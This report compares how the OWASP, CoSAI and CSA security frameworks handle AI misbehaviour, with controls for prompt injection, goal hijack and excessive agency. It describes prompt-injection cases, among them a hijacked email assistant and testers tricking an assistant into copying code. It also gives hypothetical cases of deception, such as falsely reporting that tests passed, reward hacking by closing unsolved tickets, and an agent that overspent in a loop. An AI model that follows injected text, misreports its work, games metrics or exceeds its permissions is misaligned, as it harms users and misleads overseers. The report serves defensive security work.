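# How the OWASP, CoSAI and Cloud Security Alliance frameworks treat AI model misbehaviour

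## The three consortia, their documents and the terms used

The OWASP GenAI Security Project, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) are industry bodies that publish guidance on securing AI systems. Companies consult it when they build, buy or audit applications based on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. A consortium framework is a document of this kind, which gives guidance from an industry or community body and does not have the force of law.

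The frameworks grew out of computer security, where the usual worry is an intruder, but AI systems can also do damage when nobody is attacking them. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) recounts a case from the security firm Mandiant in which an accounting agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with software tools, got stuck in a loop. It made more than 15,000 expensive calls to other services in less than an hour, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions. Model misbehaviour means harmful or unintended conduct by an AI system, whether or not an attacker caused it. A framework can treat misbehaviour as a matter of hostile input, as a failure in what the model learned, or as something to contain whatever its cause. This approach largely determines the protection a company gets from following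 the framework.

### Three bodies with overlapping members

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, runs the GenAI Security Project as an open-source community. The project began with a list of ten risks for language-model applications and now also covers agents, testing and governance. In September 2026, OWASP (2026) announced that the project had more than 30,000 members. That figure counts LinkedIn members, so it reflects the project's audience more than its authorship; hundreds of people contributed to the newest list. The security vendors F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo joined as sponsors at the same time. The project's Agentic Security Initiative writes the guidance on agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario) lists members of the initiative's review board from the US standards agency NIST, the Alan Turing Institute,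 Microsoft's AI Red Team, Oracle and Amazon Web Services.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) began at the Aspen Security Forum in 2024 and operates under OASIS Open, a standards organisation. By its first anniversary it had more than 45 partner organisations, according to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary with New Principles* (2025). Google, IBM, Microsoft and NVIDIA were among the premier sponsors, and Amazon, Anthropic, Cisco and Cohere among the general ones. Companies that train large models also help run the coalition. Staff of Google and Cisco co-chair its governing board, and staff of IBM and Anthropic co-chair its technical steering committee. The sponsors pay for the technical work, and any developer may take part in it free of charge. Its four streams cover the software supply chain, preparing defenders, risk governance and secure design patterns for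 agents.

Of the three consortia, CSA has the longest experience with formal assurance. It is a not-for-profit cloud security organisation whose members and contributors include practitioners, companies, associations and governments, and it already ran certification programmes for cloud providers when it began working on AI. Cloud Security Alliance (2025) presented its AI Controls Matrix (AICM) as the foundation for extending STAR, the best known of those programmes, to AI systems.

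The three bodies are connected. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) has welcomed OWASP and CSA to its technical steering committee. Matt Saner of Amazon Web Services sits on CoSAI's governing board and also reviewed OWASP's list of agent risks, and OWASP consulted CSA on the same list. Agreement among the frameworks is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the three groups had worked separately.

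### What each body publishes

OWASP's best-known products are lists of ten risks. The LLM Top 10 ranks the risks of applications built on large language models and gives an explanation, attack scenarios and mitigations for each. The Agentic Top 10 is a similar list for systems that plan and act with tools. OWASP also publishes a threat taxonomy, *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations*, which classifies the ways an agent can be harmed or cause harm. A development team would use the lists to set priorities and the taxonomy to check for threats it had overlooked.

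CoSAI writes design principles and papers on particular problems. Under its 2025 principles, an agentic system should be human-governed and accountable, bounded and resilient, and transparent and verifiable. These are aims for an architect, and two competent teams could meet them with quite different mechanisms. CSA's AICM is a control catalogue, with a spreadsheet of objectives and a questionnaire that an assessor can use to check a company's arrangements item by item. CSA has also published MAESTRO, a threat-modelling method for dividing a system's design into parts and identifying what could go wrong in each.

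The edition matters because several of these documents changed between 2025 and 2026. The 2025 edition of the LLM Top 10 appeared in November 2024, according to *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026), a reference page on the list. OWASP (2026) dates the next edition to 3 August 2026 on its download page. CSA released the first AICM on 9 July 2025, according to its *AI Controls Matrix v1* (2025). Version 1.1 was out by late June 2026, when Virtualization Review covered it in *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026).

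| Document | Body | Date | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Top 10, 2025 edition | OWASP | November 2024 | Ranked risk list |
| MAESTRO | CSA | 6 February 2025 | Threat-modelling method |
| AICM v1.0 | CSA | 9 July 2025 | Control catalogue (243 objectives) |
| Principles for Secure-by-Design Agentic Systems | CoSAI | July 2025 | Design principles |
| Signing ML Artifacts | CoSAI | September 2025 | Paper on tamper-proof records for models |
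| AI Incident Response Framework | CoSAI | October 2025 | Guidance on handling incidents |
| Agentic Top 10 | OWASP | December 2025 | Risk list, ASI01 to ASI10 |
| Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations v1.1 | OWASP | December 2025 | Threat taxonomy |
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security | CoSAI | January 2026 | Paper on a standard for connecting models to tools |
| The Future of Agentic Security | CoSAI | March 2026 | Report on groups of agents in companies |
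| Agentic Identity and Access Management | CoSAI | April 2026 | Paper on agents' credentials and permissions |
| AI Shared Responsibility Framework | CoSAI | May 2026 | Division of duties among suppliers and users |
| AICM v1.1 | CSA | June 2026 | Control catalogue (247 objectives) |
| LLM Top 10, 2026 edition | OWASP | 3 August 2026 | Ranked risk list |

An entry's number in the LLM Top 10 identifies a risk only when given with its year, because the order changes between editions. Excessive agency was sixth in the 2025 edition, so its identifier there is LLM06:2025. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists it third in the 2026 edition, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information. Unbounded consumption, the risk of runaway use of computing resources, is now sixth, and improper output handling fell from fifth to last. OWASP based the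 new edition partly on thousands of recorded incidents. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, a contributor to the project, described it as the first edition to weigh the community's ranking against a large body of such data. He said that excessive agency is the risk for which expert opinion and the incident data match most clearly.

CSA is preparing one more document relevant to misbehaviour without an attacker, the Catastrophic Risk Annex. Security MEA's *CSAI Foundation Advances Efforts to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* reported that the annex would extend AICM to the loss of human oversight and to uncontrolled system behaviour, with money from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. The work is scheduled to run from June 2026 to December 2027, with pilot assessments due in the first half of 2027. CSA had not set out specific controls for the annex when Virtualization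 Review's *CSAI Foundation Expands Agentic AI Security Push* (2026) described the plan in April.

### The kinds of misbehaviour

Prompt injection is text or other input that makes a language model act against its developer's or user's intentions. Suppose an employee asks an office assistant to summarise an email thread, and one message hides an instruction to reply with the full conversation and earlier attachments. The assistant stops summarising and sends the files. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) uses this example, a variant of the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot, to explain what OWASP calls agent goal hijack. The term refers to the change in the agent's goal, which prompt injection causes in this example.

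OWASP uses the term "excessive agency" for giving a system more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs, which can turn a bad output into a damaging action. An assistant that summarises email only needs to read messages. If it can also send and delete them, a misreading may lead to a lost or leaked message, and the person who set the permissions bears much of the responsibility.

Deception occurs when a model misleads people or monitoring systems in a way that serves the objective it is pursuing. For example, a coding assistant might report that all tests passed when it ran none, and have its work accepted as a result. The link to an objective distinguishes deception from an ordinary mistake. The definition applies whether or not the model has anything like a conscious intention.

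Models can also acquire wrong goals in training. In goal misgeneralization, a model keeps its abilities in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one, even though its training feedback was correct. For example, a scheduling assistant trained in an office where everyone likes early meetings is rightly rewarded for finding early slots, but it may learn to look for early slots rather than convenient ones. Moved to a firm where people prefer later meetings, it negotiates as skilfully as before but still books everyone for eight in the morning. In reward hacking, the measure itself is flawed, and the model scores well on it in a way that defeats its purpose. A support assistant scored on the number of tickets it closes can raise its score by closing tickets without solving anything.

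Both are alignment failures, meaning misbehaviour that comes from what the model learned to pursue rather than from an attacker or a fault in the surrounding software. Deception is also one when no one instructed the model to deceive. CoSAI's principles, as summarised by OASIS Open, ask for controls "ensuring alignment with expected business outcomes", which is a looser use of the word than a match between a model's learned goals and its designers' intentions.

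A model can produce false or harmful outputs without having a hidden goal. For example, a shop's chatbot might invent a refund rule and state it confidently, and a customer might rely on it. A household assistant might recommend mixing two cleaning products that together give off poisonous gas. OWASP classifies false but credible outputs as misinformation.

### Attackers and learned behaviour

Asking who would want to break into a system, and how, is an efficient way for security engineers to find the flaws that matter, because conventional software follows its code and many of its flaws are harmless until someone exploits them. Established threat modelling methods reflect this focus on attackers. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, reviewed six of them before proposing MAESTRO. Microsoft's STRIDE has categories such as spoofing, tampering and elevation of privilege,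 which are mostly things an adversary does. PASTA simulates attacks from the attacker's point of view. Huang found that such methods often leave out the case where an agent's goals diverge from its intended purpose.

Alignment research starts with training, because that is where a language model's behaviour comes from. Developers reward some outputs over others, and nobody writes down the rule the model ends up following. That rule may match the developers' intentions in every case they checked and differ from them in the next. An adversary can make the mismatch worse, but it can occur without one, and developers will not find it by searching for points of entry.

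Even writers who have noticed the gap still tend to look for an attacker. Huang illustrates goal misalignment with a stock-trading agent that maximises losses once corrupted, and the corresponding threat in MAESTRO's top layer is attackers manipulating an agent's goals. Most of the short definitions of the Agentic Top 10 in Sotiropoulos's slides also refer to attackers, poisoned material, crafted prompts or compromised components. Only the definition of cascading failures expressly allows for a fault as an alternative to a malicious event. However, the fuller account of rogue agents, ASI10, adds "behavioural drift" to its causes.

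One way to connect the two traditions is to treat the agent itself as a potential threat. Sotiropoulos advises teams to treat an agent's odd behaviour as they would an insider threat, the security term for an employee who abuses legitimate access, and CoSAI titled an August 2026 post *Treat Your Agent Like an Insider Threat*. The comparison is useful in practice because precautions against insiders, such as narrow permissions and separation of duties, do not require knowing the insider's motive. It does not explain why a model misbehaves or help developers train one that behaves well.

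Anthropic and Microsoft both argued that existing US definitions of a security incident do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm, in filings summarised by Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) introduced the term "control incident" for an incident in which agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.) An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that behaviour produced by a prompt injection therefore counts as instructed. It also notes that the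 system is the target of a cybersecurity incident but the source of a control incident.

In-Q-Tel, a firm that invests on behalf of US intelligence agencies, had already drawn this distinction in a 2021 white paper. The paper sorted AI failures into intentional ones, such as data poisoning, and unintentional ones, such as unauthorised decisions and user error. In-Q-Tel reproduces it in its *IQT AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026). NIST may now build the distinction into its main guidance on incident response, with one part for cybersecurity incidents and possibly another for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Every document in the table above predates the October definition.

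### Where a control can act

A control against misbehaviour can act in four places, the first of which is the input. Input validation means checking, filtering or separating what enters a system so that hostile content cannot steer it, for instance by stripping hidden instructions from an email before the model reads it.

Containment, or control on the system's authority, limits what the system can reach or do without changing its input, so that damage stays small whatever caused the bad output. Its tools include narrow permissions, spending caps, human approval for risky steps and sandboxes (closed environments for running software). A capable agent can still find weaknesses in these limits. According to National Law Review, the US agencies tell developers to expect that AI agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations.

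Behavioural monitoring means watching a system's actions at run time for departures from what is expected or allowed. It is limited by how well the watcher understands normal behaviour and how quickly someone or something responds. The remaining place to act is the model itself, where developers can use training to change what it has learned and then evaluate the result before release.

Sotiropoulos's summary of key mitigations covers these places unevenly. It recommends cleaning prompts, restricting tools, sandboxing, limiting the rate of actions, logging and watching for drift. It also recommends regular red teaming, a form of evaluation in which testers try to provoke failures. It recommends nothing about how to train the model. The omission is reasonable for an audience of companies that rent their models, since they could not act on such advice.

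Three questions make entries in such different documents comparable: what cause the entry names, who applies the control, and whether the control still works with no attacker. The second matters because AICM, for example, distinguishes five roles, from the provider that trains a model to the customer that uses it, and a measure that only the provider can take is of little use to the customer. For the third, a control counts as working if it would still prevent or limit the damage when the same harmful behaviour occurs without an attacker. The four places and the three questions are this report's own and do not come from OWASP, CoSAI or CSA. Sotiropoulos, for example, divides the same measures into prevention and detection.

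In one case from the Mandiant report that Help Net Security covered, testers persuaded an internal assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise and gave it access to their own repository on the code-hosting site GitHub. GitHub was on the company's list of approved domains, so the assistant copied sensitive code to the repository. A filter that recognised the false pretext would have stopped the attack, but it would not stop an assistant from sending code to the wrong account by mistake. A rule restricting the assistant to the company's own GitHub accounts would have guarded against both.

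An input filter would not have helped with the runaway accounting agent, because there was no attacker's message to catch. The company deploying the agent could have limited the bill by setting a spending cap. An alarm on call volume would have helped if somebody had acted on it within the hour. Better training might have made the loop less likely, but that is up to whoever trains the model.

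## Prompt injection and hijacked goals

Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM Top 10, now considers prompt injection unavoidable, even though it seems to be the kind of misbehaviour that input validation is best suited to stop, because text entering the system causes it. He told the software security company ReversingLabs that when the list first appeared three years ago, prompt injection felt comparable to SQL injection, in which attackers break into websites by typing database commands into ordinary form fields. Programmers had learned how to prevent SQL injection, and developers expected to avoid most prompt injection by taking enough care.

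### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by surname. If the programmer builds the database command by pasting the surname into it, a visitor who types a fragment of a command instead of a name can make the database reveal or delete records. A parameterized query prevents this by sending the command and the surname separately, so the database never treats what the visitor typed as part of the command.

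A language model has no equivalent. It reads a context window, a single sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) that holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's question, any documents the application has fetched and any tool results. Developers label these parts and train models to give the standing instructions priority over, say, a web page, but the model learns that priority as a tendency, and no separate mechanism enforces it. Respan (2026), a company that sells testing tools for AI applications, explains that anything the model reads can therefore work as an instruction. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that every mitigation lowers the probability of an injection, but not to zero.

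An attacker can give an AI application instructions without ever contacting it. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide for security testers, describes instructions planted in a wiki page, an issue title or a tool's response. Some use invisible characters that a human reviewer would not notice. Images and audio can carry instructions too. If the assistant saves the text to its long-term memory, a single successful injection can also affect later sessions.

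The damage depends on what the assistant can do. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) describes the "confused deputy", an agent that has more privileges than the person using it. If such an agent can run any database query, a user with no access to the payroll table can try to persuade the agent to read it for them. The database returns the data because the agent is authorised to request it.

OWASP's definition of prompt injection does not require an attacker. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, input from a legitimate user also counts if it changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. In one scenario in OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, a company puts an instruction in a job description to identify applications written with AI. An applicant unaware of the instruction uses a language model to improve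 a CV and accidentally triggers the instruction. A filter could still help here, because the input contains a stray instruction that it could catch.

### The entries and their controls

OWASP covers the problem in three documents. LLM01, Prompt Injection, is the first entry in both the 2025 and 2026 editions of the LLM Top 10. OWASP's threat taxonomy includes T6, Intent Breaking and Goal Manipulation, in which an attacker redirects an agent's planning and objectives. ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, is the first entry in the Agentic Top 10. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that OWASP divides the two lists by whether the model is a component of an application or acts in its own right. The email assistant that forwards attachments to a stranger falls under both, because LLM01 describes how the attacker got in and ASI01 describes what happened to the agent's goal.

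CoSAI's paper on the Model Context Protocol, the standard for connecting models to tools, usefully lists failures of input validation separately from failures to keep data apart from control. Validating what a model sends to a tool is a largely solved problem, because the tool is conventional software. It can check a file name against a list of permitted folders, for example, or use parameterized queries. No comparably firm check exists for a web page that the tool returns to the model, so validation there remains an open problem. CoSAI has announced a second version of this guidance.

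The table sorts the main controls by where they act.

| Where it acts | Control | Entries | Does it work without an attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Filter incoming text and treat outside content as untrusted | LLM01:2025, LLM01:2026, ASI01 | Only if the input contains a stray instruction |
| Input | Check what the model sends to a tool | CoSAI's input-validation category | Yes, for values outside the permitted range |
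| Authority | Give tools and credentials only the access the task needs ("least privilege") | LLM01:2025, LLM01:2026, ASI01 | Yes |
| Authority | Require human approval for high-risk actions | LLM01:2025, ASI01 | Yes, if the reviewer spots the error |
| Run time | Check an agent's plans, and have a second model flag departures from its goal | T6 | Yes, if the departure is visible |
| Run time | Log activity and compare it with normal behaviour | ASI01 | Yes, if somebody responds |
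| Model | Test with simulated attacks | LLM01:2025, ASI01 | Partly, since testers are looking for attacks |

OWASP presents T6 as an attack, but the controls for it can also work without an attacker. A second model that compares an agent's actions with its assigned task could detect a departure caused by either a malicious web page or a quirk of training. However, the second model also reads text, so an attacker may be able to fool it, and it can only detect departures from a clearly stated goal.

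LLM01:2025 also advises developers to state the model's role and limits in its standing instructions. This is easy and often helps, but those instructions are in the same context window as the hostile text. SC Media reports that in the 2026 edition OWASP warns against relying on such hidden material as the only control over permissions.

Most of these measures are for the company that builds or deploys the application. The model's provider is responsible for training it to resist manipulation. Wilson told ReversingLabs that providers keep getting better at this, but he thinks attackers are improving their techniques faster.

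### Designing for a model that will be fooled

The 2026 edition bases its design advice on this pessimism. Invicti quotes its advice to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. For prompt injection, according to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP tells builders to assume that the model's instruction boundary will eventually fail, and to restrict what the model may do and what its outputs can reach.

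Even a good filter is not enough against a persistent attacker. Suppose a filter stops 99% of injection attempts and each attempt is independent. An attacker who tries 200 times has a probability of 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may need far fewer. Narrower permissions don't change the chance of getting through, but they limit what an attacker gains from each success. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, a company that sells login and authorisation software, gave ReversingLabs the example of an agent that can reach one record instead of the whole database.

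OWASP already doubted in LLM01:2025 that a foolproof method of preventing prompt injection existed, and it recommended least privilege and human approval. In 2026 it changed the emphasis, making that caveat about one risk the principle behind all ten entries. Hayes sees a clear break between the editions, reading the 2025 list as holding out some hope of a model that would resist being fooled and the 2026 list as giving up that hope from the start. The change is smaller than he suggests. SC Media, in a series on the 2025 list produced with OWASP, told readers that nobody was going to "patch" their way out of prompt injection. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, likewise describes a list that keeps its core threats and reorders its priorities.

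OWASP also retains input validation, but a design should no longer depend on it. In Respan's account of the 2026 edition, the prompt injection entry still covers checking model inputs. Pete Pickerill, co-founder of the database company Liquibase, therefore overstated the change when he told ReversingLabs that every mitigation on the list is about limiting damage after an injection succeeds.

Filters that stop most injection attempts are worth keeping because they reduce harm from actions the system is allowed to take, which containment does not limit. Any useful system must be allowed to take some actions. If a customer service assistant may issue refunds of up to $50, a user can manipulate it into issuing many of them, each within the limit. OWASP's taxonomy also warns that agents can combine tools in unexpected ways. An agent might fetch sensitive data with one permitted tool and use another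 to place it in a reply that the user can see, without breaking either tool's rules.

The 2026 edition also recommends checking, before deployment, whether an agent can read private data, take in untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. An agent that can do all three is in danger. HackerDNA reports that OWASP adopted this check from the programmer Simon Willison, who calls the combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of these abilities closes the most damaging route for an attacker. The email assistant has all three, so its developer could, for instance, take away its ability to send messages.

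Which ability the developer removes matters more when there is no attacker. If the assistant can read only trusted messages, outsiders can no longer hijack it through them, but it can still send a salary list to the wrong person by mistake. Removing its ability to send would prevent both kinds of leak. A company that uses the trifecta only to keep out attackers might just restrict what the assistant reads and believe it had dealt with the risk.

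Wilson's description of the doctrine is broader than the maxim about fooled models because it also covers models that fail on their own. In OWASP's announcement, he spoke of "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and of putting enforceable controls around what systems can access, decide and do. OWASP has also accepted a donated Agent Control Standard, which it presents as a step towards practical enforcement while agents are running.

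Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, agrees with the doctrine in principle but told ReversingLabs that he expects companies to misread it and add approval steps and policy checks in front of the agent. Conventional software can be reviewed before release because its behaviour is fixed, but an agent produces its behaviour afresh each time it runs, so nobody can approve that behaviour in advance. He would rather invest in detecting failures quickly, finding their causes and letting the system adapt.

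His objection is stronger against approval steps than against permissions, because a reviewer who approves an agent's plan has to predict what the agent will do with that approval. If the agent's credential doesn't allow it to delete files, deletion fails whatever leads the agent to try it, so nobody has to predict its behaviour. Quick detection also helps, but it comes too late for actions that can't be undone, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger.

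### How OWASP ranked the 2026 list

OWASP based the earlier editions on practitioners' judgement alone. For the 2026 edition, it also collected records of 7,714 incidents. According to ReversingLabs, the team built classifiers to sort the records into categories, and these identified 6,639 incidents with enough detail to sort. The remaining 14% or so did not contribute to the ranking.

OWASP gave the practitioners' vote about three-quarters of the weight and the incident data about one-quarter. The project leaders told ReversingLabs that they favoured the vote because the list is a consensus product and one noisy year of data should not overturn the judgement of hundreds of people. They thought a quarter was enough to move an entry by a tier where the vote and the data differ widely.

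In this example, which uses invented scores out of 100, practitioners worry most about risk A, but it hardly appears in the incident data.

| Risk | Vote | Incidents | Score at 75/25 | Score at 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 10 | 73.75 | 52.5 |
| B | 70 | 80 | 72.5 | 75 |
| C | 30 | 95 | 46.25 | 62.5 |

A comes first at OWASP's weights, with a score of 73.75 (0.75 × 95 + 0.25 × 10), but last at equal weights. Because the vote counts three times as much as the incident data, a rival must lead by more than three points in the incident data for every point it trails in the vote. B trails A by 25 points in the vote, so it needs a lead of more than 75 in the incident data, but its lead is only 70. On this scale, a risk that leads the vote by more than about 33 points would stay first regardless of the incident data.

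Prompt injection stayed first in OWASP's top ten because of the vote. By incident count alone, it would have dropped off the list. Its rank is therefore evidence of what practitioners fear, not a finding from thousands of incidents. Excessive agency, by contrast, rose with support from both the vote and the incident data.

### Why the incident data contain so little prompt injection

OWASP's explanation for the low count, which Invicti reports as the "defense effect", is that teams work hard to prevent prompt injection, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database and the count understates the danger. This is plausible, and a low count that results from strong defenses would be no reason to remove them.

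The explanation could protect the ranking from almost any evidence. If a high count shows that a risk is serious and a low count shows that people are defending against it, no count could lower its rank. The explanation therefore needs independent evidence that the defences are working, and OWASP's results on other risks provide a partial test. Practitioners also ranked the disclosure of sensitive information highly, and companies have spent years trying to prevent data leaks. If effort alone kept incidents out of public databases, leaks should be scarce in the data too. Yet Infosecurity Magazine reports that practitioners' perception of this risk closely matches the recorded incidents.

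Defences could explain the difference only if they worked much better against prompt injection than against leaks. That is hard to reconcile with OWASP's own guidance, in which, according to HackerDNA's summary, OWASP admits that no reliable prevention exists. Both could be true if containment works, since many injections may change what a model does without causing damage worth reporting. The low count would then be due more to limits on the model's permissions than to filters. Incident counts are not enough to show which explanation is right, but records of blocked attempts or a comparison of companies with strong and weak defences could be.

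Other explanations have nothing to do with defence. Public vulnerability databases are incomplete. *SQLi Disclosures and the Last Five Years (Transparent Statistics)* (Jericho, 2015) made this point about CVE, the standard public catalogue of software flaws, in response to a claim that SQL injection was surging. CVE is not guaranteed to cover every public disclosure, so a count of its entries partly reflects how the catalogue works. Prompt injection fits such a catalogue especially badly because there is often no faulty line of code to list or fix. SC Media describes it as a linguistic vulnerability, not a programming bug. A company that finds the problem in an assistant built for its own staff also has little reason to publish it.

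Classification may lower the count further. In the email assistant example, the attacker used prompt injection, but the company noticed a leak of attachments. A classifier that had to choose one category could reasonably file the case under sensitive information disclosure or excessive agency. If this happens often, the incident data will undercount prompt injection and overcount its effects.

The security writer Daniel Miessler, who has led OWASP projects, criticised its older data collection on similar grounds. Vendors submitted datasets that reflected their business and training, and in his view the result was "not science". The 2026 team used public databases instead of vendors' submissions, which removes one source of bias but leaves any bias in the databases. The defence effect is probably part of the explanation, but OWASP has not shown that it is the main part. The heavy weight on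 the vote is easier to defend on the simpler ground that the data are poor.

### Would the data show misbehaviour without an attacker?

The answer depends on which databases OWASP used. A vulnerability database lists flaws that somebody could exploit, so it may leave out a case where an agent deletes the wrong folder because it misunderstood a request. A database of AI harms lists incidents that caused damage, so it can include such a case. Invicti's account of OWASP's sources mentions only vulnerability databases, while ReversingLabs, Respan and Cyber Security News also mention AI-harm records.

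The results suggest that the incident data includes some cases without an attacker. Misinformation ranked near the top of that data, though voters placed it near the bottom, and a model can produce a false statement without an attacker. A person can see these failures from the outside, but a model that pursues the wrong goal and still produces acceptable work may give nobody a reason to file a report.

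*GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, another public collection, is maintained by emmanuelgjr and sorts incidents by OWASP's categories. It draws on many sources, including OWASP's incident roundups. The collection includes real exploitation, breaches and misuse, published vulnerabilities, attacks demonstrated by researchers and detailed red-team findings. It excludes cases of bias or unfairness unless they involve a security element such as stolen data, and it takes only the security-related part of the AI Incident Database, which covers a broader range of harms. It also has one entry for each attack probe in garak, a tool that scans models for weaknesses. Under these rules, an attack that someone has only demonstrated can enter the collection more easily than a case in which an agent did real damage by mistake.

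Even a complete collection would lose information if it recorded only the type of harm. The accounting agent that ran up $50,000 in cloud charges would fit OWASP's category of unbounded consumption. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that an attacker and an agent caught in a loop can each exhaust the budget and worsen service for everyone else. If the case were recorded only under that category, developers would have a reason to cap spending but wouldn't learn why the agent kept going.

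## Excessive agency and limits on what a system can do

A language model can mislead a reader with text alone, but it can delete a file or send an email only if a developer has connected it to software that can. Excessive agency is the risk of giving the model too much access to such software. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the vulnerability that lets unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs lead to damaging actions, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction".

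The entry ranked eighth in the 2023/24 edition, according to Coralogix's *Understanding Excessive Agency in LLMs*, and is now third, as LLM03:2026. The definition and root causes that Infosecurity Magazine reports from the 2026 edition match those of 2025, so the entry's rank seems to have changed more than its content.

### A definition that leaves out the cause

OWASP uses "agency" to mean a system's ability to call functions or work with other systems through extensions, which some vendors call tools, skills or plugins. Writing a file or sending a message counts, but as Coralogix points out, generating text alone does not. Developers often let the model choose which extension to use. An agent also uses the result of one step in the next, so if it misidentifies a folder at the start, it may later empty the wrong one.

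The definition places the vulnerability in the system around the model. If a model wrongly decides to delete a customer's records, that decision is the malfunction, and the vulnerability is that the system lets it happen. OWASP lists common triggers for such malfunctions, some of which involve no attacker. A model may make something up because of a harmless but badly worded prompt, or because it performs poorly. It may also follow an injected instruction from a malicious user, a compromised extension or another compromised agent. The list does not mention a model that learned the wrong goal in training, but the definition still covers that model's actions.

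OWASP names three root causes of excessive agency. To illustrate all three, suppose a company wants an assistant that reads documents and answers questions about them.

- **Excessive functionality:** The developer installs a third-party extension that can also modify and delete documents. An extension left over from testing would be the same kind of fault, as would one meant to run a single system command that lets others through.
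- **Excessive permissions:** The extension logs in to the document store with a privileged account that can open every employee's files, although the assistant serves one employee at a time.
- **Excessive autonomy:** The assistant may delete a document without asking anyone to confirm.

A developer who fixes one of these may leave the others in place. Removing the delete function from the extension does not change the account's rights, so a second extension using the same account could still delete files.

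OWASP uses the phrase "root cause" in an unusual way. When a model deletes a document, OWASP treats the root cause as somebody having given the model the power to delete it, whereas an investigator would normally want to know why the model tried to. OWASP's approach makes the developer responsible for the outcome even when the model's behaviour remains unexplained.

### Prevention and damage limitation

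OWASP lists eight controls that can prevent excessive agency. Four of them limit what the system can do by giving the model fewer extensions, putting fewer functions in each, avoiding open-ended extensions and keeping permissions to a minimum. For example, if an application needs to save its output, an extension that can only write files is safer than one that runs system commands, which would let the model do almost anything on that computer. A shopping assistant that recommends products only needs to read one table of the product database, and the database's permissions should block all other access.

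OWASP also recommends that actions on a user's behalf run with that user's own permissions, and that a person approve high-impact actions. Under "complete mediation", the systems that receive the agent's requests check each one against policy instead of relying on the model to decide whether an action is allowed. This matters because a model that has misunderstood its task may also misjudge its authority. The eighth control is to sanitise inputs and outputs.

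OWASP lists logging and rate limits separately from these eight, saying they "will not prevent" excessive agency but can limit the damage. A log can show that an archive was deleted, but it can't restore the archive. A rate limit slows the system down and gives a monitor more time to notice a problem, so it helps little without monitoring.

The distinction works well when a single action does the harm, but less well when the harm builds up over many actions. The runaway accounting agent in Mandiant's report spent only about $3.30 on each call, so no single call did much harm. A limit of 500 calls an hour would have kept that hour's bill below $2,000, which is close to prevention in practice. A company that reads OWASP's distinction too literally might give rate limits a low priority in the systems where they would help most.

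### The mailbox assistant, with and without an attacker

OWASP illustrates the entry with an email-summarising assistant whose extension can read and send messages. Hidden instructions in an email make the model forward sensitive information to the attacker, which resembles the EchoLeak variant.

OWASP works through only this hostile version. In a second version, without a malicious email, an employee asks for a summary of a long thread about a supplier's contract, including a colleague's note on the highest price the company would accept. The model writes a good summary but wrongly concludes that the participants should have it, and sends it to everyone on the thread, including the supplier.

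| Control | Hostile email | Model errs on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Filter incoming mail for instructions | Works some of the time | Fails, because the mail contains nothing hostile |
| Use an extension that can only read mail | Works | Works |
| Give the assistant read-only access to the account | Works | Works |
| Have the user review and send every message | Works if the user notices | Works if the user notices |
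| Run the assistant with the user's own permissions | Does not stop the leak | Does not stop the leak |
| Have the mail server block outside recipients | Works if the attacker's address is outside the company | Works, because the supplier is outside the company |
| Limit the rate of sending | Helps only if the leak takes many messages | Does not help, because one message is enough |
| Log what the assistant does | Helps afterwards | Helps afterwards |

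The two read-only controls work in both versions because neither depends on what the model was trying to do. They also back each other up. If a later update adds a send function to the extension, the mail service will still block outgoing messages because the assistant's login does not permit sending.

Running the assistant with the user's own permissions fails in both versions. It would keep the assistant out of other people's mailboxes, but this user is allowed to read the thread and write to the supplier, so the assistant could too.

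Human review may work better against an attacker than against an honest mistake. A message full of passwords going to an unknown address is easy to spot, but a summary addressed to people already on the thread looks like ordinary work, so the user will see the problem only if they remember the note about prices.

Even a read-only assistant can do some harm, because limiting its tools doesn't make its summaries accurate. If it reports that the supplier has accepted a price when the supplier has refused it, the employee may act on the mistake.

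### Neither input validation nor alignment

The mailbox example shows how excessive agency differs from hostile input and unchecked output. Input validation is meant to catch the hostile email, but the second version of the example doesn't contain one. OWASP includes input sanitisation among its eight controls, but the other seven would be useful even if every input were harmless. OWASP covers the failure to check a model's outputs in a separate entry.

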